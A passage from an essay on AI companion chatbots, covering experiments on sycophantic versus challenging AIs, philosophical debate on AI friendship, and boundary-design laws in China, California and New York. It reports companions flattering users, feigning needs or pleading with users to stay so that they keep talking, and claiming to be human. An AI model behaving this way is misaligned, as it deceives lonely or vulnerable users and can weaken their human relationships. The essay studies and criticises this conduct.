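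The study offers little support for Perry's argument about losing practice. Participants did not spend less time with others, and those with the sycophantic AI were as willing as the neutral group to accept that they might be wrong. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or see that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral AI did. Cheng and colleagues found larger effects on people's judgement, but they compared sycophancy with criticism, so part of the difference may come from what people learned from being criticised.

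Two results do lend some support to Perry's view. After one conversation with the sycophantic AI, people felt more strongly that they had talked about their problem enough. Over three weeks, the sycophantic group also became almost as inclined to ask the AI for advice as to ask friends and family. A survey of social time would miss this kind of change, because someone can see friends as often as usual but stop telling them anything difficult. Hannah might still see Joan every Saturday but discuss the quarrel only with her companion.

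Three weeks is also short, and none of the studies measured social skill directly. They mainly support a different worry from Perry's, which is that people may keep seeing their friends but find them disappointing compared with software that understands its users without any effort from them.

### Would a more challenging AI be better?

People liked the challenging AI less. Its users felt less understood than users of the sycophantic AI, found the conversations less helpful, felt worse afterwards and were less inclined to follow the advice. They were also less certain of their own views, which may have been a good thing given the topics. The three groups did not differ in emotional wellbeing. Ibrahim and colleagues compared social satisfaction mainly between the sycophantic and neutral AIs, so it is unclear whether being challenged helps people's friendships.

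The challenging AI wasn't a good example of candour either, because it had hidden instructions to point out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning whether or not the user was mostly right. If a friend objected to everything, their objections would be about as uninformative as constant agreement.

When people could choose, 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic AI. This group more often said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but not that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to call its advice objective. The researchers conclude that offering users a choice of personality probably won't protect them from sycophancy.

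That seems right, though nearly half chose one of the others, so some people do want a less flattering companion. Participants also chose after only three exchanges with each AI. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the appeal of a friendly manner faded over a month, and the appeal of flattery might fade too. Perry doubts that companies will wait to find out, because a user's long-term development doesn't naturally fit with "engagement-driven metrics", a phrase Neuroscience News quotes from the commentary.

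### Can a companion be a friend?

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI companion can be a friend. If it can't, holding it to the norms of friendship may seem odd.

The most common objection is that software doesn't care about anyone. Lott and Hasselberger accept this but make a less familiar argument, that Hannah can't be a friend *to* her companion. Friends care about each other's good for its own sake. A vet who treats animals well only for the money, and would harm them for a higher fee, doesn't care about them in this way. Lott and Hasselberger argue that a person can care about something for its own sake only if it has a good of its own.

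They explain this by comparing a car with a camel. Sand in the fuel line is bad for a car much as cyanide is bad for a camel. But a car is in good condition only in relation to what people want from cars, even when those people are collectors who love a car for its beauty or history. A camel's heart and lungs serve the camel's own life, which can go well or badly whatever anyone else wants. On this view, people can be friends with animals but not with today's chatbots, which are tools like the car.

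Unlike a car, a chatbot presents a character, whose life can seem to go well or badly. Lott and Hasselberger answer this point with an imaginary program called Lamentbot, which plays someone in despair so that therapists can practise responding with compassion. When the software works perfectly, the character is miserable. So a user who wants the best for a chatbot might mean the program or the character, and what is good for one can be bad for the other.

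Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, think friendship requires less. On their account, it needs only good intentions on both sides and mostly rewarding interactions, and people can already have this with AI. They argue that feelings are just a sign of what matters. Suppose Shelly and Sam both want the best for Charlie. Shelly is emotional and is overjoyed when Charlie succeeds. Sam is depressed and feels little, but may want Charlie's success even more. Sam is no worse a friend for feeling less, so the strength of a feeling can't be what makes someone a friend.

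This is a good argument against requiring strong feelings, but it does less to show that chatbots qualify. Sam does want something for Charlie, but it is much less clear that a chatbot has intentions of its own, and a company may have trained it to keep people talking. Earp and colleagues describe relationships with AI as layered, because the provider shapes how the user and the software interact. Hannah may have to ask what the company wants for her as well as what her companion appears to want.

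Lott and Hasselberger's argument is also a problem for Weijers and Munn's more modest account, which drops the requirement for feelings but still requires good intentions on both sides. If a chatbot has no good of its own, Hannah's good intentions towards it have no object. Weijers and Munn could reply that wishing the character well is enough, but then a devoted reader might meet half of the requirement for friendship with a character in a novel.

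Lott and Hasselberger have the better case about present-day software, at least for friendship in its fullest sense. Their argument is about existing systems, so the conclusion could change if a future system had interests of its own. Weijers and Munn point out that if friendships with AI are real, companies may owe users a warning or compensation before ending a service. Even if the friendships are not real, users' grief after the Replika update suggests that companies owe them some care.

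The philosopher Valerie Tiberius separates ideal friendships, which people value for their own sake, from relationships that are only useful or enjoyable. In *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?* (Sventek, 2026), she says that chatbots can't be ideal friends for now because they can't care about us, but that they can be fun, give good advice and help some people get better at talking to their friends. Many human relationships are also good in this limited way.

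But Tiberius would consider it a dystopia if chatbots replaced human relationships, however much fun they were. A chatbot that never causes grief, and that users can switch off without consequences, is poor preparation for human friendship. Lott and Hasselberger go further and reject the idea of a tool that fixes loneliness, partly because such tools may weaken people's ability to make friends. The trials don't yet show that happening, and comfort from a tool can still help someone through a bad night.

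### Honest and simulated friction

An AI companion can follow some norms of friendship without being a friend, but it could follow others only by pretending to be something it isn't.

| Norm | What a companion could honestly do | What would be pretence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candour | Tell Hannah that shouting at Joan seems unfair, and why | Criticise something trivial to seem independent |
| Reciprocity | Suggest something Hannah could do for Joan | Claim to need Hannah's support |
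| Limited time | Stop at midnight because Hannah asked it to | Claim to be tired or busy |
| Other ties | Encourage Hannah to ring Joan | Act jealous when she does |
| Repair | Admit a mistake and correct its advice | Act hurt until Hannah apologises |

Candour is in the right column because software can be accurate without caring about the truth, just as a thermometer can. Véliz told the Harvard Gazette that chatbots don't track the truth and will tell people whatever they prefer to hear, which is a fair description of a sycophantic model. For Hannah, it matters whether the reply depends on what happened or on what she hopes to hear, and developers can test that by changing one while keeping the other the same.

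A companion's candour is still worth less than Joan's in some ways. The companion has heard only one side, so it should often ask a question before giving a verdict. It also risks nothing by speaking up, whereas a friend who criticises Hannah risks the friendship. People seem to care about what support demands of the person giving it. The Association for Psychological Science describes experiments in which people rated supportive messages lower once they learned that an AI had written them. One explanation is that they value the time and effort behind human empathy.

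Respecting a user's other relationships is easier for a companion, because it doesn't have to pretend anything. ElliQ, a social robot mentioned in the same article, prompts users to contact people they love and keep up their social routines. Such prompts also allow for a kind of reciprocity. Li suggested that students who chatted with Sam missed the chance to support someone else. If Hannah's companion reminded her that Joan had a job interview on Thursday, it would direct her care to someone who could benefit from it.

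Pretending to be hurt or busy is different because it deceives the user, even when the aim is to teach good manners. A companion that sulked when Hannah was rude, or took an evening off, would expose her to more of the friction that Perry values. But it would be simulating needs, as some companions already do when they plead with users to stay, usually to keep them talking.

Users would also learn the wrong lessons from a companion that simulates hurt. When Joan is hurt, Hannah learns something about Joan, such as that she hates being shouted at in public. A companion's simulated hurt reflects its training and instructions, so Hannah can't learn from it how anyone feels. She could apologise to the companion for keeping it waiting and still not know what upset her friend. Users who found out that the hurt was simulated would also have reason to distrust the companion's candour, which is more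 useful to them than feigned feelings.

Perry said at a conference that Nautilus covered that a chatbot can take someone's perspective and express a wish to relieve their pain, but when it claims to share the pain, "it's just faking it". By that standard, a chatbot could say "being kept waiting for an hour would upset most people" but not "I'm heartbroken for you".

An AI companion should also be honest about why it sets a limit. It can truthfully tell Hannah, "It's nearly three, and you've asked me this four times," which gives her two good reasons to stop. It shouldn't say "I need to rest now," because it doesn't need rest. If it is stopping because she has used up her free messages, it should tell her that, so she doesn't mistake a limit that protects the company's revenue for one that protects her sleep.

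Simulation is acceptable when the purpose and the pretence are clear. Therapists who practised on Lamentbot would know that nobody was in despair. Hannah could likewise ask her companion to play Joan, to rehearse an apology and find out how it might go wrong. The companion could interrupt, sound hurt or refuse to forgive her without deceiving her. The rehearsal would be imperfect because the companion would base Joan on Hannah's description, and the real Joan might be less angry or have a better excuse.

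Researchers still need to find out how much honest friction people will accept from a companion, and whether it helps. The *FRX* project at George Mason University plans to add "prosocial friction" to an AI's empathic replies, to see whether people can still feel validated while thinking more carefully. Its researchers expected to begin collecting data in autumn 2026. A useful follow-up would be to check whether people who complained to the AI about a friend then had the difficult conversation with that friend.

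## Which boundaries help and what laws require

China, California and New York have already written rules on how AI companions may behave, without waiting for that research. By July 2026, twelve American states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Most of these rules concern *boundary design*, the product choices that limit what a companion remembers, when and how long it engages, what it affirms, and how a conversation or relationship ends. Researchers have tested some of these limits on chatbot users. For others, the best evidence comes from gambling, and for the rest there is no evidence.

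### From disclosure to design

Early American laws mostly required disclosures. New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours in a long one. California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026, according to Technology Law's *California Enacts Landmark Age Verification, Social Media Warning, and AI Chatbot Safety*. (The privacy group EPIC lists July 2027, which is when companies must start filing annual reports.) SB 243 requires a notice if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. Every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Both laws require a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts.

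China's Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026, go further. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. According to a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), companies may not make it their goal to replace users' social lives or to make users dependent. They may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and they need a parent's consent to offer children under 14 any other companion service. When a user asks to leave, the company must allow it without prolonging the conversation.

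The full text of China's rules requires a reminder for anyone who uses an AI companion continuously for more than two hours, and a separate message for users who show signs of dependence. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) and Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) instead describe a two-hourly reminder for users who seem dependent.

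The newest American laws protect minors and regulate chatbot design. California's governor vetoed a strict bill in 2025 but signed another, SB 1119, in September 2026. The law imposes time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). New York's second law bans 12 "unsafe AI companion features" for under-18s. These include flattery, encouraging secrecy, and suggesting that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026), as well as building emotional dependency (Xinhua, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*, 2026).

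| Law | Start | Reminders | Other limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York, first law | November 2025 | All users, every three hours: not human | Procedure for suicidal thoughts |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Minors, every three hours: take a break, not human | Procedure for suicidal thoughts; no sexually explicit content for minors |
| China's Interim Measures | July 2026 | All users, every two hours: time spent | Action on signs of dependence; no virtual partners or relatives for minors; right to copy and delete chats |
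| California SB 1119 | Signed September 2026 | Time limits for minors | Risk assessments, independent audits, alerts to parents |
| New York, second law | January 2027 | None reported | 12 banned features for under-18s |

Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compared a draft of China's rules with earlier American laws. Xin concluded that the American approach lets users decide how close to get to an AI and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China's treats users as vulnerable and tries to influence how the AI is designed. The contrast still holds for adults but has narrowed a good deal for minors, since New York will soon regulate how a companion talks to a 15-year-old in more detail than China does.

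China's rules are less clear about which products they cover. When the draft appeared, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that much would depend on whether it applied only to companions or to virtually all chatbots. The final version exempts work assistants, customer service and educational tools if they don't provide sustained emotional interaction. But people can turn an ordinary assistant into a companion by confiding in it every night, and the rules don't specify whether the assistant would then lose its exemption.

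### Memory the user can inspect, limit and erase

If Hannah could read her companion's memories, she could find the complaint about Joan that keeps coming up and delete it. *Relic and Gumi* (Verì, 2026) describes one of the most detailed designs for this kind of control. Gumi is a companion with an invented personality and daily life, and Relic is the software that governs what Gumi can remember and do.

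Relic is designed to store a memory only if the user asks Gumi to remember something, agrees to Gumi's suggested wording, corrects an older memory, or continues a subject they have already confirmed. In one example, a user mentions moving too fast and barely sleeping. Gumi offers to remember those words and ask about them the next day. If Gumi later describes the user as "accelerated" and the user replies that they were just happy, the user's version replaces Gumi's.

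Each memory also has an expiry date, a count of how often Gumi has brought it up, and a setting for whether Gumi may do so again. By default, Gumi follows up once and then drops the subject. The user can ask Gumi to forget something or pause a topic, which keeps the memories but stops Gumi from using them.

These limits would address a problem with ordinary retrieval, in which a memory that comes up once becomes more likely to come up again. Hannah's complaint would expire unless she chose to keep it. She might also decline to save "Joan never makes time for me" if she had to approve it first.

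This interrupts people and takes some effort. A person who is upset at 2 a.m. may agree to anything to dismiss the question, and few people will want to check a long list of memories every week. Deleting memories can also backfire. If Hannah erased everything about Joan after a bad night, the companion would lose the record of the phone call that ended their last quarrel.

Nobody has shown that memory controls reduce dependence. In a pilot, Verì and one acquaintance each used a version of Gumi for about a month. Neither corrected or deleted a memory, and the pilot did not deliberately test those functions. Relic does not yet have a page where users can see everything Gumi may recall.

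Switching memory off might not make people less dependent either, since memory had little effect on attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Privacy and sycophancy are stronger reasons to let users control memory.

China's rules let users copy and delete their interaction data, and require companies to get separate consent before training models on the sensitive parts. The article on deletion mentions chat records but not the summaries that software makes from them. If a company deleted Hannah's chats but kept her memory profile, she could no longer reread the chats, but the profile would still affect the companion's replies. A regulator might well decide that the profile also counts as interaction data, but the text doesn't make this clear.

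Governor Kathy Hochul said New York's second law would bar chatbots from keeping sensitive information about a minor's physical and mental health, LaCasse reports. This protects teenagers from leaks and from having a record of one bad month kept for years. It could also prevent a companion from remembering what helped during a teenager's last panic attack.

### Break reminders and time limits

A reminder interrupts the user but lets them decide whether to continue, while a time limit ends the session. Both restore some of the friction that constant availability removes.

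The legal thresholds for reminders are high, and most regular users report sessions well short of them. On her bad night, Hannah used the app from two until four. China's two-hour reminder would have arrived at about the time she stopped, and an American three-hour reminder would not have arrived at all. Reminders based on continuous use also miss people who open the app thirty times a day for two minutes at a time, which is closer to how reassurance seeking works.

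None of the companion studies described so far tested a break reminder. The nearest evidence is from gambling. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) examined a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive plays on an online slot machine. A plain message ended 0.67% of the sessions that reached it. A version with information about other players' behaviour and common mistaken beliefs about gambling ended 1.39%. The added information roughly doubled the effect, but almost everyone kept playing after either message.

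The comparison with companions is loose. People who have played 1,000 times in a row are unusually hard to stop, and they may be trying to win back money. Companion users have no losses to recover, so they might be easier to interrupt. But a companion, unlike a slot machine, can respond to complaints about the reminder, and an agreeable one might tell Hannah that she deserved a little longer.

Time limits have slightly more support, since 15 minutes of use a day was enough to bring relief in the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. No one has tested whether such a limit also prevents a habit.

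A fixed limit can also cut someone off during a crisis. A 16-year-old who reaches it while describing suicidal thoughts needs the conversation to continue, or a person to take over. A limit that Hannah sets for herself is less intrusive, and she knows better than a legislator when she needs to sleep. She can probably remove it at 2 a.m., though, so an app might let her tighten it immediately but make her wait a day to loosen it.

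### Reminders that the companion is not human

Several laws also require reminders that the user is talking to software. These reminders are most useful for people who don't already know this. Young children may be confused, and some companions claim to be human or to have human experiences. But most adults who use a companion know it is software, and Cheng and colleagues found that labelling advice as AI-written did not reduce its influence on people's judgement.

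Repeated reminders that a companion isn't real may also hurt the people with the least company, who may already find that fact painful. One Reddit user missed an AI boyfriend whenever they were offline, but wrote that "when I'm chatting, I feel bad because they're fake". A notice every three hours would remind such users of something they already know and feel bad about, without giving them anyone else to talk to. They might feel more ashamed, or come to think of the companion as the only one who doesn't push them away.

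This objection is plausible but untested. Some users might find a reminder steadying, particularly if they have begun to confuse role-play with ordinary life. I think telling users at the start that the companion is an AI, and answering honestly whenever they ask, would achieve most of the benefit of disclosure. Later reminders could then cover something the user may have lost track of, such as the time. China's two-hour reminder does this, while New York's three-hour reminder repeats that the companion is an AI.

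### Acting on signs of dependence

In China, Article 18 requires a company that notices a user seems excessively dependent or addicted to remind them, with a pop-up or similar message, that the replies come from AI. It doesn't define the signs or say how accurate detection must be, which matters because even a fairly good detector would often be wrong.

A hypothetical app has a million users, of whom 2% are dependent. Its detector correctly flags 80% of the dependent users and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 16,000 dependent users and 49,000 others, so about three quarters of the flagged users would not be dependent. Many of those 49,000 might simply be affectionate or frequent users. A gentle message would do most of them little harm, but suspending their accounts could hurt them.

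Relic's anti-dependency controls work less visibly. The software is designed to flag patterns such as escalating dependence, talk of an exclusive attachment, or distress when Gumi doesn't reply. The flag goes to a human researcher and is never stored in Gumi's memory. Relic then turns it into instructions for Gumi that leave out the label. Gumi might become less effusive, send fewer unprompted messages, and avoid suggesting that the relationship is exclusive or that the user should feel guilty for being away. If the user raises the subject, Gumi can mention other sources of support.

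When an unprompted message is due, the software separately checks whether the user has paused the topic, whether it is night and whether Gumi has already asked. Sending nothing is a normal outcome. The companion described earlier, by contrast, was instructed to treat a user's absence as possible coldness.

Gumi never tells the user that they seem dependent, partly because Verì doesn't want the companion to sound like a clinician. A pop-up is blunter but more open. If Hannah noticed that her companion had become less warm and nobody explained why, she might think she had done something wrong. Participants in a study can agree beforehand to this kind of hidden adjustment, but a commercial app would need to explain it clearly.

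The pilot also had a much harsher rule, under which the software was supposed to suspend Gumi automatically if it found a marker of dependence. That would take the companion away without notice from the person likely to miss it most. Neither participant triggered the rule, so nobody learned how it would work. Verì also wrote 180 test scenarios, but their replies were scripted, so they check the software's rules rather than a real companion's behaviour.

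### Disagreement when it is warranted

Candour is one of the better-tested boundaries. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were more willing to apologise after criticism than after approval, even when the tone was warm. But candour tends to make users feel less understood, and many prefer flattery.

The laws address agreeableness indirectly, though New York's second law explicitly mentions flattery. China prohibits companies from pleasing users so much that users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. An April 2026 California State Senate summary of SB 1119 listed measures to prevent sycophancy among the bill's aims.

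Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told ABC News that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, leaving it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, telling a nervous 14-year-old that her essay is good is flattery only if the essay is not good. The law also covers suggestions that the chatbot is a real person with opinions. A cautious company might make its companion avoid judgements altogether, so a teenager who had treated a friend badly would get neither flattery nor an honest answer.

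Regulators could use benchmarks to make such rules more precise. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) designed *INTIMA* to measure how models respond when users treat them as companions. It has 368 test messages covering 31 kinds of companionship behaviour. The scoring sorts what a model does in reply into three groups:

- Companionship-reinforcing behaviour includes flattering the user, acting human, encouraging isolation and trying to keep the user talking.
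- Boundary-maintaining behaviour includes directing the user to other people, admitting to a lack of professional expertise, explaining the limits of software and declining to be treated as a person.
- Neutral replies do neither.

The four models tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4) reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. All four are now old. The balance differed between models, which suggests developers have some control over it.

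A high boundary score doesn't necessarily mean that a companion is good for people. *INTIMA* scores what the model writes, not what the user does next, and a reply can maintain a boundary when none is needed. If Hannah wrote that she and Joan had made up, "I'm only an AI and can't share your happiness" would count in the model's favour, even though "I'm glad you rang her" would be the better reply.

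### Encouraging human contact

A companion can encourage human contact by asking who else knows about a problem, helping to write a message, or suggesting a phone call. It can also do this clumsily. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) quotes a user who had been telling a companion called Riku about something good that had happened. Riku thanked the user, then shocked them by saying that the user also had to meet people and tell them about their life.

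Riku's advice may have been sound, but giving it in response to good news made the news seem like a sign of a problem. "That's wonderful, have you told your sister?" would encourage the same thing without implying that the user had talked to Riku too much. That reply could still hurt someone who has no sister or friends. A companion that has this information might suggest a class or a volunteer group, or just congratulate them.

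The most direct evidence is the experiment in which students reported more contact with people the day after discussing good social interactions with an AI. The result is encouraging, but the exercise was short and structured. Researchers still need to test whether occasional suggestions from a long-term companion lead to more contact after several months, or whether people learn to ignore them.

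No law in the table requires an AI companion to suggest calling a friend. China's rules come closest, because companies must be able to guide users on emotional boundaries and may not aim to replace social contact. Liu Xiaochun, a legal scholar in Beijing, told Xinhua that users who confuse virtual and real relationships should be encouraged to spend more time with friends and family.

The laws are more specific about emergencies. Chinese users must give their age and details such as a guardian or emergency contact when they register. If someone clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, the company must offer help and notify that contact. California's SB 1119 requires alerts to parents. Either rule could save a life. But many people confide in a chatbot because they fear what their family would think, and some teenagers may say less once they know a parent could hear about it. These protections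 will work best if companies explain in advance exactly what would lead them to contact someone.

### A less intimate role

A company can also give the companion a different role, such as a coach or study partner instead of a girlfriend. The best evidence for this is Kirk and colleagues' trial, in which relationship-seeking chatbots increased separation distress without improving health, while less relationship-seeking ones grew more appealing. Users therefore seem to lose little over a month when a chatbot simulates less intimacy.

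Giving a companion a less intimate role can reduce users' comfort in the moment if the companion also becomes cold and formal. It should probably stay warm but make no claims of love, need or exclusivity.

But a practical role can still be unsafe. Agarwal and colleagues collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions, including those for Replika and Character.AI. They used a language model to find 8,207 interactions with companions that users described, and to assign each a role based on what the AI had done. The most common role was friend (36%), followed by romantic partner (31%) and coach (13%).

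The model also checked for six signs of behavioural addiction. One was life disruption, meaning harm to offline relationships, work or personal goals. It appeared in 25% of interactions with coaches, 19% with guardians (companions that protect or warn the user) and 17% with friends, and was less common with romantic partners. Romantic partners were more often associated with strong attachment (15%) and with using the companion to change one's mood (38%).

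One possible explanation is that people notice when they are spending too long with an AI girlfriend, while time with an AI coach feels productive, even if it takes up every evening and leaves none for other people. A coach also gives advice, and bad advice about a job or a marriage can do damage that an affectionate chat can't.

More ordinary explanations are also possible. People look for a coach when something in their life is already going wrong, so the disruption may have come first. Conversations with a coach are also about goals, so users have more occasion to mention goals they have missed. The roles describe single interactions, not products or whole relationships. If someone's AI boyfriend told them how to treat an injury, that exchange could count as one with a guardian.

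The threshold for a sign of addiction was also low. The study counted two signs when one user sent an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and ended up blushing and "completely distracted at work". On a sample of 40 interactions, the model's labels for these signs matched human judgements 80% of the time. Like the other Reddit studies, this one can't show how common these problems are among companion users generally.

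So the study doesn't show that coaches are more dangerous than romantic companions, but it does suggest that regulators shouldn't assume a companion is harmless because it is called a coach. Agarwal and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for high-risk roles and give romantic companions as the example, which is slightly at odds with their result on life disruption.

Current law treats intimacy as the main danger, at least for minors. China bans virtual partners and relatives for minors, and New York bans companions from claiming a relationship with them. Both places still allow a virtual coach for a 15-year-old, but other rules apply to it, such as New York's ban on flattery. Those rules may matter more for a coach than the relationship bans do.

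### Why companies may do too little

A company that sells subscriptions or extra messages usually earns more when people stay longer. Suppose an app has 100,000 subscribers who each pay $10 a month. It introduces a midnight cut-off, which gives 20,000 of them more sleep, but 3,000 others move to an app without one. The company loses $30,000 a month and earns nothing from the extra sleep. The people who gain most may include non-customers, such as a user's friends and children.

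Competition is unlikely to correct this, because users mostly can't easily tell which companion would be better for them in a year's time. They choose on first impressions, which favour a friendly and flattering companion, and the harm builds up slowly.

Users can move quickly to other chatbots, as they did in China. When the new rules took effect, Alibaba immediately closed the companion feature on Qwen, while ByteDance gave Doubao users three months to transfer their data to its sister app, Maoxiang. Several other chatbot operators then reported an influx of users from both services, according to Sixth Tone. If only one company sets limits, its most attached users may therefore move to a competitor that has none.

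Companies have reasons to act, because companions that plead or cling annoy people and scandals are expensive. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Some companies have also made changes that no companion law required at the time. In August 2025, OpenAI began reminding ChatGPT users to take breaks during long sessions. The next month it added controls that let parents set quiet hours and turn off memory on a teenager's account. Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for under-18s, and Anthropic trained a newer model to be less sycophantic about relationships.

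Some of these measures were only loosely voluntary, since OpenAI's parental controls and Character.AI's ban both followed teenagers' deaths and lawsuits. Companies can also reverse such changes when public attention moves elsewhere. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether users go to bed after a break reminder or just dismiss it.

Rules that apply to every company reduce the competitive disadvantage of acting first. That may be one reason OpenAI supported SB 1119, which also applies to its competitors. Chen Liang, a law dean in Chongqing, told Xinhua that China's rules will encourage companies to stop maximising engagement. The effect of such rules will depend largely on enforcement. The highest fine under China's rules is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, which is trivial for ByteDance or Alibaba, but the authorities can also order a company to shut a service down. New York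 can seek up to $25,000 per violation, which a company with a million teenage users would have to take seriously if a court counted each flattering conversation as a separate violation.
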